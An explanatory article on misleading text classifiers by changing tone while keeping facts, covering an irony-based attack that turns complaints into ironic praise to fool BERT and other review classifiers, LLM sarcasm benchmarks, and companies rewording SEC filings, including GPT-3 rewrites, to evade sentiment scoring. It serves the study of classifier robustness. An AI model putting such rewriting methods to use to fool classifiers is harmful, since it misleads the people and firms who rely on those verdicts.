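# Misleading text classifiers by changing tone while the stated facts stay the same

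## Facts, tone and how a text classifier decides

A text classifier is a computer program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list: positive or negative, spam or not spam, urgent or routine. The label can change when a writer changes only the tone of the text and leaves the facts alone. Yi and Huang (2024), in *IAE*, give a pair of Chinese sentences that comes to roughly this in English:

- He is a terrible goalkeeper; he let in six goals.
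- He is a talented goalkeeper; he let in six goals.

Both sentences report the same six goals. Only the evaluating word differs, changing from blame to praise. A human reader still recognizes the second sentence as blame, perhaps a nastier kind, but a program that relies on the word "talented" will label it positive.

In *Sarcasm as Contrast between a Positive Sentiment and Negative Situation*, Riloff, Qadir and colleagues (2013) observed that many sarcastic posts on Twitter pair a positive sentiment with a situation most people dislike, as in "Oh how I love being ignored". Human readers don't need a negative word to see that the situation is bad. They know from common knowledge that being ignored, taking an exam and feeling sick are bad, and so are six goals to anyone who follows football. They notice that the praise doesn't fit the event and conclude that the writer doesn't mean it.

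### Stated facts and sentiment cues

Stated facts are the people, events, numbers and claims that a text asserts, as opposed to how it evaluates them. In "the train came forty minutes late, which was a disgrace", the forty minutes are a stated fact, even if the train was actually on time, because the term covers false assertions as well as true ones. "Disgrace" is a sentiment cue, a word or phrase that signals approval, disapproval or emotional intensity. Polarity is the direction of a sentiment: positive ("a superb lunch"), negative ("a dismal lunch") or neutral ("a lunch at noon"). A word's polarity depends on what it describes. "Delicious" is praise for a lunch but, as Yi and Huang point out, not for a man.

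Irony means saying something that literally expresses a judgment contrary to the one intended, such as "lovely weather" in a downpour. Sarcasm is irony aimed at a target, such as saying "how good of you to join us" to a colleague who arrives an hour late. Understatement describes something as weaker or less serious than the speaker believes it is, or than the facts warrant, as when a driver who has written off the car reports "a bit of a bump".

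Yi and Huang break a sentence like the goalkeeper one into a central word (goalkeeper), an evaluation word (terrible) and a detail (the six goals). The sentence is straightforward if the evaluation word has the same polarity as the whole sentence, and ironic if the two differ. One can therefore make a tone rewrite, a version of a text meant to change its sentiment cues and keep its stated facts, by swapping the evaluation word and leaving the detail. In real texts, though, a single word sometimes carries both evaluation and detail. "Crushing" in "crushing chest pain" conveys alarm, but it also describes the pain, so deleting it removes a symptom along with the tone.

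Computer scientists treat tone rewrites as a kind of adversarial example. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example in text as an altered sentence that preserves the original meaning but makes the model misclassify it. Yi and Huang sort the older methods by the size of the change. Some attackers alter characters, for instance by misspelling a word. Others replace words with synonyms, paraphrase the sentence or add an irrelevant one. Irony fits the definition only if "meaning" refers to what the writer intends, because irony reverses the literal evaluation. A tone rewrite doesn't need an attacker, since many people write sarcastic reviews or play down their symptoms without thinking about a classifier.

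### Three ways to reach a label

The simplest classifier uses a word list. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) mention one in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, the MPQA Subjectivity Lexicon, which has 6,885 entries, including positive words like "admirable" and "dazzling" and negative words like "awful" and "catastrophe". A program can add one for every positive word in a text, subtract one for every negative word, and take the label from the sign of the total. If the list contains "terrible" and "talented", the first goalkeeper sentence scores −1 and the second +1. The program counts only sentiment words, so "six" and "goals" do not affect either score.

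Programmers can fix some of these problems. Jurafsky and Martin describe a common method for handling negation, in which the program adds a prefix to every word between a negation such as "not" or "never" and the next punctuation mark. The "like" in "didn't like" then counts as a different word from plain "like". Irony usually has no marker word that could trigger a similar rule.

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model that someone has trained further on labelled examples of one classification task. The language model is a neural network that has already learned, from a very large body of text, to predict words from the words around them. Many experiments start from BERT, a fairly small model from Google. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special marker in front. The network represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers,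 and recalculates these vectors layer by layer, so that each one comes to depend on all the other tokens. The marker's final vector stands for the whole text. A last layer multiplies it by a table of weights to get one score per label, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities:

probability of label k = exp(score of k) / sum of exp(score) over all labels

Scores of 2, 0.5 and 0 for positive, neutral and negative, for example, become about 74%, 16% and 10%, and the verdict is "positive".

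Here the vectors carry the sentiment cues along with everything else in the text. "Talented" and "six goals" both shift the marker's vector, and because the vectors depend on context, the network could in principle represent something like "praise for a bad result". Whether it classifies that combination as negative depends on the labelled examples. If few of them are ironic, training does little to move the weights in that direction.

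A zero-shot classifier is a general language model that gets the task in a prompt and needs no labelled examples. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, another chapter of their textbook, use the prompt "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:". The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". If these are 0.30 and 0.12, the program labels the sentence positive and ignores the remaining 0.58, which is spread over other tokens. Many users instead let the model write its answer, which a program then matches to a label.

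When labels are longer than one token, comparing only their first tokens can fail. "Very positive" and "very negative", for example, begin with the same token. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, instead add up the logarithms of the probabilities of all the tokens in each label, then rescale the results to sum to one. They tested eleven openly available models on five datasets covering topics, customer requests, sentiment and fact-checking. The most accurate set-up used Gemma 4 31B and averaged 80% correct. They also note that smaller fine-tuned models often still beat larger zero-shot ones, though the gap is closing. The study used ordinary test texts, so its results don't measure resistance to tone rewrites.

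A zero-shot classifier conditions on the cues along with the rest of the text when it computes the next token. It learned to associate those cues with labels during general training, where words like "positive" presumably tend to follow praise. The prompt also matters, because identifying the sentiment the writer intends is a different task from judging whether the wording is positive.

### How training picks up a surface cue

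A surface cue is a feature of wording that goes along with a label in the training data but does not make the label correct. Suppose an editor collects 200 news reports, half of them true and half false, to train a classifier that flags the false ones. Some reports use alarmed wording ("shocking", "outrage") and the rest are calm. The counts are invented:

| | False reports | True reports |
|---|---|---|
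| Alarmed wording | 90 | 10 |
| Calm wording | 10 | 90 |

A rule that ignores every claim and flags alarmed wording gets 180 of the 200 right. Another rule that checks the claims against public records might get only 170 right because the records are incomplete. Training searches for weights that reduce the error on the labelled examples, and by that standard the wording rule is better. It is also much easier to compute from the text alone.

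Training adjusts the weights gradually. Each of the ninety alarmed false reports pushes the weight on alarmed wording towards "false", and each of the ten alarmed true reports pushes it back. These pushes shrink as the classifier's probability for the right label rises. Once the classifier labels 180 of the examples correctly from their wording, most of the remaining push towards a better rule comes from the other twenty.

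If someone rewrites the 90 alarmed false reports in calm prose but keeps every claim, the wording rule goes from flagging 90 of the 100 false reports to flagging none, though all 100 are still false.

Accidents of this kind happen even when the classifier chooses the right label. Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with naive Bayes, which ignores word order. It estimates from the training texts how common each word is under each label. To score a new text for a label, it multiplies the estimates for the text's words by the label's share of the training texts. They train it on five tiny film reviews, three negative and two positive, and give it "predictable with no fun". It correctly labels the review negative, with a negative score nearly twice the positive one. But "fun" counts towards positive because it appeared in a positive review, and "no" counts towards negative only because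 a negative review contained "no surprises", not because it negates "fun".

A trained classifier may not use a correlation that exists in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this on a task where the classifier gets two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, the odds of the contradiction label are nearly three times as high when the word "never" is present (an odds ratio of 2.86). They selected ten wording patterns linked to a label, had a language model edit each pattern out of sample texts while keeping the relation between the two sentences, and measured how far the classifier's probability for the linked label fell. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a closely related model, relied on six. One pattern affected neither model, even though its odds ratio was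 about 10.

When Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same test on film reviews, none of the 13 word patterns they could test had a significant effect, as they had expected. They argue that sentiment words are not a spurious cue in a sentiment task, because they are what the label measures. That seems right for sincere reviews, where "awful" is a good reason to answer "negative". The test is limited evidence about irony, though. It covered a single training run of BERT, and the edits were meant to keep each review's sentiment, so other sincere words probably remained to support the classification, whereas an ironic rewrite replaces the sincere words with insincere ones.

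### Which label should stay fixed

We can say a classifier went wrong after a tone rewrite only if we specify which label should have stayed the same, and this depends on the task.

For a customer review, the correct label depends on the intended sentiment, meaning what the writer thinks of the product. This is the most delicate case, because tone is one of the ways writers express what they think. Without the six goals, "he is a talented goalkeeper" in the second goalkeeper sentence is plain praise, and a classifier that switches to "positive" is correct. Because the irony depends on that detail, an experimenter has to check that readers still take the rewritten text as negative, as Yi and Huang did with theirs.

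Whether a news report is true depends on its claims and on the world, not on its choice of adjectives. A classifier that detects neutral language, however, should change its verdict when the tone changes.

For hate speech, the harmfulness label should stay the same when only the tone changes. A post urging a town to drive out a minority is harmful whether it sounds furious or cheerful. Some cases are debatable, because a rewrite that removes a slur or softens a threat may also remove some of the harm.

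Medical urgency depends on the patient's physical condition. A patient who writes "My chest has hurt for three hours and my left arm is numb" needs the same response whether the next sentence is "I'm terrified" or "probably nothing, sorry to bother you".

### Counting changed verdicts

A text flips when the classifier gives its rewrite a different verdict from the original, and the flip rate is the share of texts that flip. Recall is the share of texts truly in a class that the classifier assigns to that class. The two measures can lead to rather different conclusions. In an invented example, a classifier labels ten patient messages, four urgent and six routine, and then labels casual rewrites of the same ten.

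| | Originals | Casual rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages labelled urgent | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Routine messages labelled routine | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Recall for urgent messages | 75% | 25% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Three messages flipped from urgent to routine, a flip rate of 30%. Two of those flips are dangerous mistakes. The third corrected an error, because the classifier had labelled a routine message urgent. As a result, accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, understates the damage. It drops by only one message, while recall for the urgent messages falls from three in four to one in four.

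Macro-F1 reflects both kinds of error. It is the average of the F1 scores for each class, where F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and precision is the share of the texts given a label that belong to that class. Among the rewrites, the classifier labels only one message urgent, and that label is correct, so precision for the urgent class is 1, recall is 0.25 and F1 is 0.40. For routine messages, precision is 6 out of 9, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.80. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.60.

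Every class has equal weight in that average, so poor performance on a rare class lowers it as much as poor performance on a common one. Accuracy can hide such a failure. In an extreme example from Jurafsky and Martin, 100 of a million tweets are about a certain company's pies. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate, but its recall for the tweets the company wants is zero.

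A flip rate also needs to be compared with the noise floor, the rate at which a classifier changes its verdict when given the same text twice, as some classifiers occasionally do.

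## Irony and understatement in customer reviews

Companies with thousands of reviews often use a classifier to separate complaints from praise. Yi and Huang wrote a program that attacks such classifiers by turning plain complaints into ironic ones. They tried it on Chinese reviews from Amazon and Meituan, a takeaway platform.

### How the program makes a complaint ironic

The program uses the same three parts as the goalkeeper sentences: a central word, an evaluation word and a factual detail. It first looks for the evaluation word. Standard software tags each word's part of speech and parses the sentence, and the program picks out an adjective that describes a noun, such as "terrible" with "goalkeeper".

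The program then chooses a positive adjective that suits the noun. Yi and Huang compiled a table of 30,111 nouns and 114,383 noun-adjective pairs from reviews, social media comments and news. They marked a pair as positive if it appeared more often in positive sentences than in negative ones. Choosing from these pairs keeps the program from calling a man "delicious". If several positive adjectives fit, it chooses the one that gives the most probable sentence, based on how often neighbouring words occur together in a large body of text. If none fits, it uses a general word that means roughly "fine".

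Finally, the program adds a remark, such as "It is really praiseworthy". Yi and Huang included this stage because swapping one word often isn't enough when the rest of the review still sounds negative. The program tests each remark from a stock of all-purpose praise on its own classifier, the local model. It keeps a remark that makes the local model output "positive", or the longest remark if none does. The local model stands in for the victim, the classifier under attack, which the program never queries.

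### How far the verdicts moved

Yi and Huang counted one-star reviews as negative and five-star reviews as positive. They set aside 500 negative reviews from each site for the test and trained the local and victim models on separate halves of the rest. They attacked three kinds of classifier: TextCNN, a small network that looks for telling runs of three to five words; BiLSTM, which goes through the text word by word in both directions; and BERT. Since every test review is negative, accuracy here is the same thing as recall for complaints. These are the results for Meituan:

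| | TextCNN | BiLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 88.5% | 89.4% | 93.4% |
| Ironic, remark chosen with a local TextCNN | 46.4% | 20.4% | 45.6% |
| Ironic, remark chosen with a local BiLSTM | 32.4% | 41.6% | 54.2% |
| Ironic, remark chosen with a local BERT | 70.0% | 87.6% | 37.0% |

At worst, irony cuts BERT's accuracy from 93.4% to 37.0%, so BERT reclassified at least 56 of every 100 complaints as praise. On the Amazon reviews, its accuracy falls from 94.4% to 53.8%. Yi and Huang also ran two older attacks, which replace important words with lookalikes or with words that sound the same. Both misled BERT much less than irony did, leaving its accuracy at 83% or higher on both sites. However, the lookalikes cut TextCNN's accuracy to 26.0% on Meituan, lower than irony did.

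The choice of local model affects only the added remark, because the program picks the replacement adjective without using that model. Yet BiLSTM's accuracy is 20.4% with one set of remarks and 87.6% with another. The higher figure is a drop of less than two points, even though the program had swapped in praise wherever it could. So for BiLSTM, at least, the extra sentence of praise seems to cause nearly all of the drop in accuracy, and the ironic adjective rather little. Results for the swap alone would settle this, but Yi and Huang don't report them.

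### Whether readers still see a complaint

To check that the rewritten reviews were still negative, Yi and Huang asked four students, all native Chinese speakers, to judge a mixture of 100 originals and 100 rewrites. For Meituan, the students' votes matched the intended polarity of 91 originals and 86 rewrites. For Amazon, the figures were 90 and 84. The rewrites were less fluent, with the Meituan average falling from 4.25 to 3.50 on a five-point scale.

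The main finding holds even if BERT was right about every rewrite that the students didn't take as negative. In the worst case, BERT labelled 63% of the Meituan rewrites positive. If 86% of those were still complaints to a human reader, BERT was wrong about 54% of the test set.

The choice of sample is a bigger worry, because the students saw only successful rewrites. Elsewhere in the paper, Yi and Huang count a rewrite as failed if it doesn't fool the classifier or if it loses the original sentiment, so they may have dropped some of the most confusing texts before anyone rated them. The clumsiness of the rewrites may also have helped the students, since an out-of-place compliment at the end of a complaint hints that something is wrong with the text.

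Rewording of any kind changes some labels. In *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, Shroff (2026) instructed two small language models to paraphrase 5,000 English Yelp reviews without changing the sentiment. Between 11.5% and 17.7% of the reviews then got a different label, depending on the classifier and the paraphrasing model. BERT's losses under the irony attack are several times larger, so rewording alone can't explain them.

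### What irony needs

Yi and Huang also examined 100 failed rewrites. The largest group, 38, failed because the evaluation had little to do with the rest of the text. Another 29 failed because the software got the grammar wrong. In 26, the review was longer than fifty characters and contained too many other complaints for one swap and one remark to outweigh. The remaining 7 fitted no pattern.

Yi and Huang give the example of a review saying that the food is really unpalatable and that it's better to eat at another restaurant. If the program replaces "unpalatable" with "delicious", the remaining clause is only advice. No fact contradicts the praise, as with the goalkeeper sentence without its six goals, and they conclude that the swap really changes the sentiment.

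The fact that contradicts the praise can also lie outside the text. Achi (2026), in *The Register Gap*, gives the Nigerian Pidgin phrase "You don try well well", which is warm praise at a graduation but a bitter reproach to a mechanic who has returned a car still faulty for the third time. No classifier can tell the two apart from the phrase alone. When Achi also supplied the situation, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly interpreted eight of the ten remarks whose intent contradicted their wording. The test is tiny, and Achi, who works in commercial media monitoring, wrote both the remarks and the answers. Similarly, "Wow, so fast!" on a delivery platform is sarcastic if the order took two hours, but a classifier that gets only the review text lacks the delivery time that the platform has on record.

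### How current models handle irony

TextCNN, BiLSTM and the original BERT are old models, and nobody seems to have rerun the attack on a current large language model. Related tests exist, but most of them measure something somewhat different.

One common task is detecting whether a text is sarcastic. In *SarcasmBench*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested eleven large language models on six datasets and compared them with smaller models fine-tuned for the task. At the time, the fine-tuned models did better overall. RoBERTa averaged an F1 score of 71.3, though GPT-4 Turbo beat it on two of the datasets, including one of posts from online debates, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 78.7 and RoBERTa 69.9.

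Small open models still detect sarcasm poorly. *Small Wins Big* (Majumder and Sen, 2026) tested Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 3 and Phi-4 on news headlines, half of them sarcastic ones from the satirical site The Onion and the rest sincere ones from HuffPost. Without examples in the prompt, the four models got 61% to 69% right in English and 50% to 60% in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. A fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, got 84% on the Hinglish headlines. However, it had trained on more than 18,000 headlines from the same two outlets, so it may have learned their house styles rather than how to recognize sarcasm.

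The most alarming figure for stronger models comes from *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026), but it is weak evidence about how well they judge polarity. The team wrote 300 short scenes in which someone says something indirect, and had seven models choose the speaker's emotion from a list of eight. On the sarcastic scenes the models averaged 15.2%, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini both scored slightly below 12.5%. In one scene a programmer has wiped out most of the day's work and a teammate says, "Well, that went... great." The correct answer is sadness, so a model that answers "anger" is marked wrong even though it has recognized that the remark isn't praise. Across the whole test the models overused anger and sadness, which suggests that they often detected the negative feeling but mislabeled it. Human annotators also found the labeling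 hard, and at least two of three agreed on only about half the scenes.

The closest thing to a modern version of the attack in Chinese is a test of content moderation. Zhou (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers*, wrote 300 statements, with help from language models, in a formal version and in *yinyang* style, a kind of irony on Chinese social media that mocks a view by pretending to endorse it. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and two versions of DeepSeek V4, had to label each statement as toxic, discriminatory or suspected misinformation. Their combined error rate rose from 10.9% on the formal versions to 23.5% on the ironic ones, mostly because they chose a less serious label. Four of the models had error rates of 9–19% on the formal versions and 20–42% on the ironic ones, while Kimi-K3 stayed at about 2.7%.

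It is unclear how many of these are real mistakes. When Zhou had outside annotators rate a sample, their majority vote matched the reference labels on only 18 of 34 ironic statements. The models' error rate on the sampled ironic statements was 52.4% measured against those votes and 28.3% measured against the reference labels. The increase from formal to ironic was similar by either standard, 14.1 or 12.7 points, so irony does seem to raise the error rate, but the rate itself is uncertain. Zhou also gave four models 80 harmless texts in the ironic style, and they flagged about 60% of them even though "benign" was a possible answer. The style itself seems to have made the models more likely to flag a text, so they were evidently not just reading the irony literally.

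In an example from *VakyArth* (2026), a test of implied meaning in Indian languages, someone arrives late and their aunt says in Punjabi that the VIP has come and the programme can start. All five models, including Gemma 4 31B, took this as a sincere welcome.

A classifier's confidence gives little warning that a text is sarcastic. Shroff found that a RoBERTa sentiment classifier was on average 74.1% confident in its labels for sarcastic tweets and 77.0% for others. The difference is statistically clear across thousands of tweets, but far too small to pick out the sarcastic ones. The tweets had no polarity labels, so Shroff couldn't check how often the classifier mislabeled them.

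This evidence suggests that a current model would lose much less than BERT's 56 points on the Meituan reviews, where the text usually contains the fact that contradicts the praise. Given Zhou's results, some models would probably still lose points.

### Understatement

"Not the best meal I have had" is a different problem from "a wonderful meal, I was only sick for two days". A framework from Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)²*, helps to show why. They treat a listener as weighing several strategies that the speaker might be using, such as speaking literally or ironically:

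probability of a meaning = sum over strategies of (probability of that meaning under the strategy × probability of the strategy)

Every term also depends on the remark and the situation. Suppose someone says "The weather is amazing", and the possible meanings are terrible, bad, ok, good and amazing. Under the literal strategy the remark means amazing, and under irony it means terrible. In a blizzard, a listener who gives irony a probability of 90% therefore puts 90% on "terrible", while one who gives it 10% puts 90% on "amazing". Mistral-7B made the second listener's kind of mistake when a teacher said "This one is really sharp" about a pupil who had failed an entrance test. The model put 99% on the reading that the pupil was smart.

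Understatement expresses a meaning more weakly than the speaker intends, without reversing it. Someone who says "It's a little chilly out" in a blizzard means that it is very cold. A listener who misses the understatement underestimates how cold it is but still knows that it's cold.

Litotes, or understatement by negation, as in "not bad", is less clear. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) points out that two negatives don't always make a plain positive. "Not bad" can mean anything from acceptable to excellent. "Not the best meal I have had" is literally true of every meal except one, including some very good ones, and is a complaint only by convention.

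A word list handles phrases like "not the best" badly. It scores "best" as positive, so without a rule for negation it classifies the complaint as praise. If a rule turns every word after "not" into a separate item, the new item probably isn't on the list, so the phrase scores zero and is classified as neutral. The opposite mistake also happens. *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures* (2024), a survey, reports that one sentiment program labelled "he is not too bad" negative, but criticizes the researchers for trying only one program.

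Similar arithmetic applies to a neural classifier with three labels. The softmax function from the previous section turns the invented scores below into probabilities.

| Evaluation in the review | Negative score | Neutral score | Positive score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a terrible meal" | 3 | 1 | −1 | negative, 87% |
| "not the best meal I have had" | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | neutral, 51% |
| "a wonderful meal", meant ironically | 0 | 1 | 3 | positive, 84% |

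An understated complaint gives a classifier little evidence for either "negative" or "positive", so it predicts "neutral". Ironic praise gives it strong evidence for "positive", even though the review is negative.

Nobody seems to have measured how often litotes in reviews misleads current models, but there is some evidence from work on arguments. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which covers models up to GPT-5.2, counts 2,030 errors in which a model took a factual or statistical statement literally and labelled it neutral, though the writer was using it to argue a point. One model, oss-120b, made about 1,222 of these errors. The writers had left out evaluative words altogether, which is a more extreme case than softening them.

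The best evidence on softened complaints in real reviews comes from Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026), in *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*. They tested four models on 500 French and 500 Japanese Amazon reviews, half of them negative in each language. There was no neutral label, so the models had to classify even weak complaints as positive or negative. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got between 95% and 97% right in both languages. mDeBERTa, a much smaller model, estimates whether a review implies the sentence "The sentiment is negative" more strongly than its positive counterpart. It labeled 39 of the 250 negative Japanese reviews positive.

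Rajiv and colleagues found indirect or positively framed criticism in 97% of those 39 reviews, with openings like "The design is good, but...". They don't say how common such phrasing was among the complaints that mDeBERTa classified correctly. If nearly all Japanese complaints are phrased this way, the phrasing does little to explain why mDeBERTa misclassified these 39. The large models' results are more informative. Each model labelled 82% to 85% of the same 39 reviews correctly, so it missed six or seven of them, but it made only six to eight mistakes on all 250 negative Japanese reviews. Nearly every Japanese complaint that a large model missed was therefore among the 39 that mDeBERTa missed, almost all of which contained softened criticism.

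In French, the large models made the opposite error and labelled 14 to 21 satisfied reviews negative. A satisfied review can look negative when it mentions one small fault, and about seven in ten of these reviews contained a word such as "mais" (but) or "malheureusement" (unfortunately).

Other tests also suggest that models interpret indirect meaning more accurately than reversed meaning. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) reports that, with a simple prompt, small open models correctly answered 76% to 80% of questions about indirect speech but only 40% to 64% of those about irony. Chun and colleagues included scenes with polite criticism such as "That's certainly one approach". Their seven models averaged 25.5% on these scenes, ten points higher than on sarcasm.

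Exaggeration, or hyperbole, is the opposite of understatement, and models tend to interpret it too literally. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) tested models on remarks such as a claim that a kettle cost $10,000, and most of the models gave too little weight to the possibility of exaggeration. This hardly matters for sorting reviews, because a review that calls a kettle overpriced is a complaint whatever figure it gives. It matters more when the label depends on the fact itself. In an example from *VakyArth*, a father exclaims in Malayalam that he can't even breathe in this house, and all five models interpreted this to mean that he was having trouble breathing.

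## Company filings written for machine readers

Unlike most reviewers, a publicly traded company has a reason to write with classifiers in mind, because investment funds use software to read its reports. In the United States, companies file these reports, mainly the annual 10-K and the quarterly 10-Q, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which posts them online. The reports must be truthful, but managers choose how to word them.

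### From negative words to a score

*When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) introduced the word list that became the standard tool for scoring such reports. Earlier researchers had taken their negative words from the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary. Loughran and McDonald tested that dictionary on 50,115 annual reports and found that nearly three-quarters of the words counted as negative weren't negative in a financial report. "Tax", "costs" and "liability" are routine accounting terms, "vice" is usually part of "vice-president", and "mine" may refer to a gold mine. They examined every word that occurred in at least 5% of the reports and compiled a new list of 2,337 words that usually mean bad news in business, such as "loss", "litigation" and "misstatement".

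The score is a simple percentage:

negative score = 100 × listed negative words / all words

Here are two invented sentences of sixteen words each:

- Sales declined by a tenth and the year ended with a loss of four million dollars.
- Sales were a tenth lower and costs for the year exceeded revenue by four million dollars.

The finance list contains "declined" and "loss", so the first sentence scores 2/16, or 12.5%. The second reports the same fall in sales and the same shortfall but scores zero. It would still look negative on the Harvard list, which includes "lower" and "costs".

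The method accounts for negation only when "not", "never" or one of four similar words comes shortly before a positive word. Loughran and McDonald reasoned that companies often report bad news by negating positive words ("did not benefit") but rarely negate negative ones ("not terrible earnings"). "Felony" therefore counts as negative even in a sentence about an overturned conviction.

Removing negative words from a whole report is much harder than removing them from a sentence. The 10-Ks in the sample averaged about 50,000 words, and 1.39% of those, or roughly 700 per report, were on the negative list. Reports with higher negative-word scores tended to precede slightly worse share returns over the next few days. The correlation was only −0.021, but a fund that trades on thousands of reports can still use a signal that weak.

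Loughran and McDonald expected managers who knew of a list of damaging words to avoid using them, and made their own list long partly to make avoidance harder. Managers can look up the words in the University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* (2024), which is free for academic research and available to businesses under licence.

### Companies with many machine readers

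When Luke Ellis was chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, he got coaching to avoid words that trading software might pick up. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) mentions this case and looks for the same behaviour in about 158,500 company filings from 2004 to 2016.

Cao and colleagues first identified which companies had many machine readers, using an SEC log of the internet address behind every download. They counted an address as a machine on any day when it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies, and added the web crawlers identified in the log. By this measure, machine downloads of 10-Ks and 10-Qs grew from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, and from 39% to 78% of all downloads. Among the investors they could identify, the hedge funds Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma downloaded the most.

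Cao and colleagues estimated a company's expected machine readership from the downloads of its filings over the previous four quarters, on a logarithmic scale, because a company chooses its wording before anyone downloads the new filing. When expected machine readership was one standard deviation higher, the first profitable trade after a filing came 13 to 22 seconds sooner. This suggests that some of the software was acting on the text, although a download alone doesn't prove that a program analysed it.

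The publication of the finance list in 2011 provided a before and an after. If companies write for software, those with many machine readers should have cut the listed words more than those with few, and only once the list was out. Cao and colleagues tested this with a difference-in-differences comparison, which in outline fits this equation:

negative score = b₁ × (machine readership × after) + b₂ × machine readership + controls + company effect + year effect

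"After" is 1 for filings from 2012 onwards and 0 for those up to 2010. The company effect absorbs lasting differences between companies, such as a law-heavy line of business. The year effect absorbs changes that affected all companies at once, such as the recovery from the financial crisis. The controls include size, profitability and downloads by human readers. b₂ then measures the link between machine readership and negative words before 2011, and b₁ measures how that link changed afterwards.

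The table converts their estimates into words per thousand. It shows the difference associated with one standard deviation more machine readership, or nearly six times as many machine downloads.

| | Words on the finance list | Words on the Harvard list |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2010 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Further change from 2012 | −0.9 | +0.5 |

When they compared companies within an industry, instead of each company with itself, the further drop was 1.1 words per thousand. The average filing has about 16 words per thousand from the finance list, so this is a cut of roughly one in sixteen. The rise in Harvard words suggests that some managers replaced words on the finance list with words on the Harvard list, as in the second invented sentence. This kind of comparison depends on the groups having followed similar trends beforehand, and companies with the most and the fewest machine readers did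 so until 2011, moving apart only afterwards.

Among words that only the finance list counts as negative, "restatement", "declined" and "misstatement" fell the most in percentage terms. The ten words that fell the most appeared 10% to 35% less often across all filings.

Cao and colleagues also modelled the incentive. Leaving out the part about file formats, a company's payoff is

payoff = k × share price − c × tone²

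where k is how much managers gain from a higher share price and c is the cost of an overly rosy tone, for instance in lawsuits. If each unit of tone raises the price by s, the payoff is highest when tone = k × s / 2c. Companies should therefore brighten their wording more when they need investors' money, and less when investors are likely to sue. The filings fit this pattern. The shift away from finance-list words was about a third larger among companies with the greatest need for new financing, though that difference is statistically weak. It was 40% smaller in the industries with the highest risk of litigation.

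The second event was the release of BERT in 2018. BERT depends less on single words than a word list does, so swapping a few words should improve the result less. The download data stop in 2017, so Cao and colleagues instead used the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs. They used FinBERT, a version of BERT trained on financial text, to find negative sentences in management's discussion of the year's results. After 2018, the proportion of negative sentences fell more at companies where these firms held a larger share. This is weaker evidence than the 2011 comparison because the only data from after 2018 are from 2019.

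### Changed wording or changed business

The facts in these filings can vary along with the tone. A company that corrects its accounts less often will write "restatement" less often, whether a person or a machine is reading. Cao and colleagues controlled for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives, and the result held. But these controls leave out many other kinds of bad news, such as a lost customer or a failed product.

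The Harvard list adds only a weak safeguard against the possibility that business simply improved, because it measures bad news poorly. Better business ought to reduce negative words on both lists, but most of the words the Harvard list counts are ones like "tax" and "costs", which companies use in good years and bad. Loughran and McDonald replaced it for this reason. If the companies with many machine readers had fewer setbacks after 2011, the finance count would fall and the Harvard count might hardly move.

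A smaller problem is that some companies could have reacted before 2011, because Loughran and McDonald had posted a draft online in January 2009. But early reactions would make the measured change smaller, so they can't explain why there is one.

Deliberate rewording still seems the most likely explanation for much of the drop, given the timing and the smaller effect where lawsuits are a threat. We can't determine from the filings how much of the drop came from rewording and how much from better news, or whether any fund's software produced a different result. Cao and colleagues did find that the negative score predicted share returns less well after 2011, as one would expect if managers had learned to influence it. But trading signals often weaken after publication anyway, because investors start to use them.

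### Rewriting sentences and earnings calls

In *Sentiment spin*, Leippold (2023) took negative sentences from the Financial PhraseBank, a widely used collection of financial sentences that people have labelled by sentiment. He used GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to change only their wording so that they would get past keyword methods. This worked for nearly 99% of the sentences.

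The figure is plausible, because a sentence may contain only one or two listed words and English has plenty of substitutes. It measures deception only to the extent that human readers still see the rewrites as bad news. Yi and Huang asked their students to make the same kind of check on the ironic reviews. The figure also applies to single sentences, while a 10-K has hundreds of listed words. But Loughran and McDonald were relying on a long list being hard to avoid, and a language model removes most of that difficulty.

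Leippold notes that financial researchers like word lists because they seem transparent. Anyone can see which words produced a score, which also helps people who want a better score. Leippold recommends context-aware methods such as BERT, which can learn that "costs exceeded revenue" is bad news even though none of the three words is on the finance list. These methods can also be misled, and Leippold and Can Turetken (2024) later attacked such models in *Battle of Transformers*.

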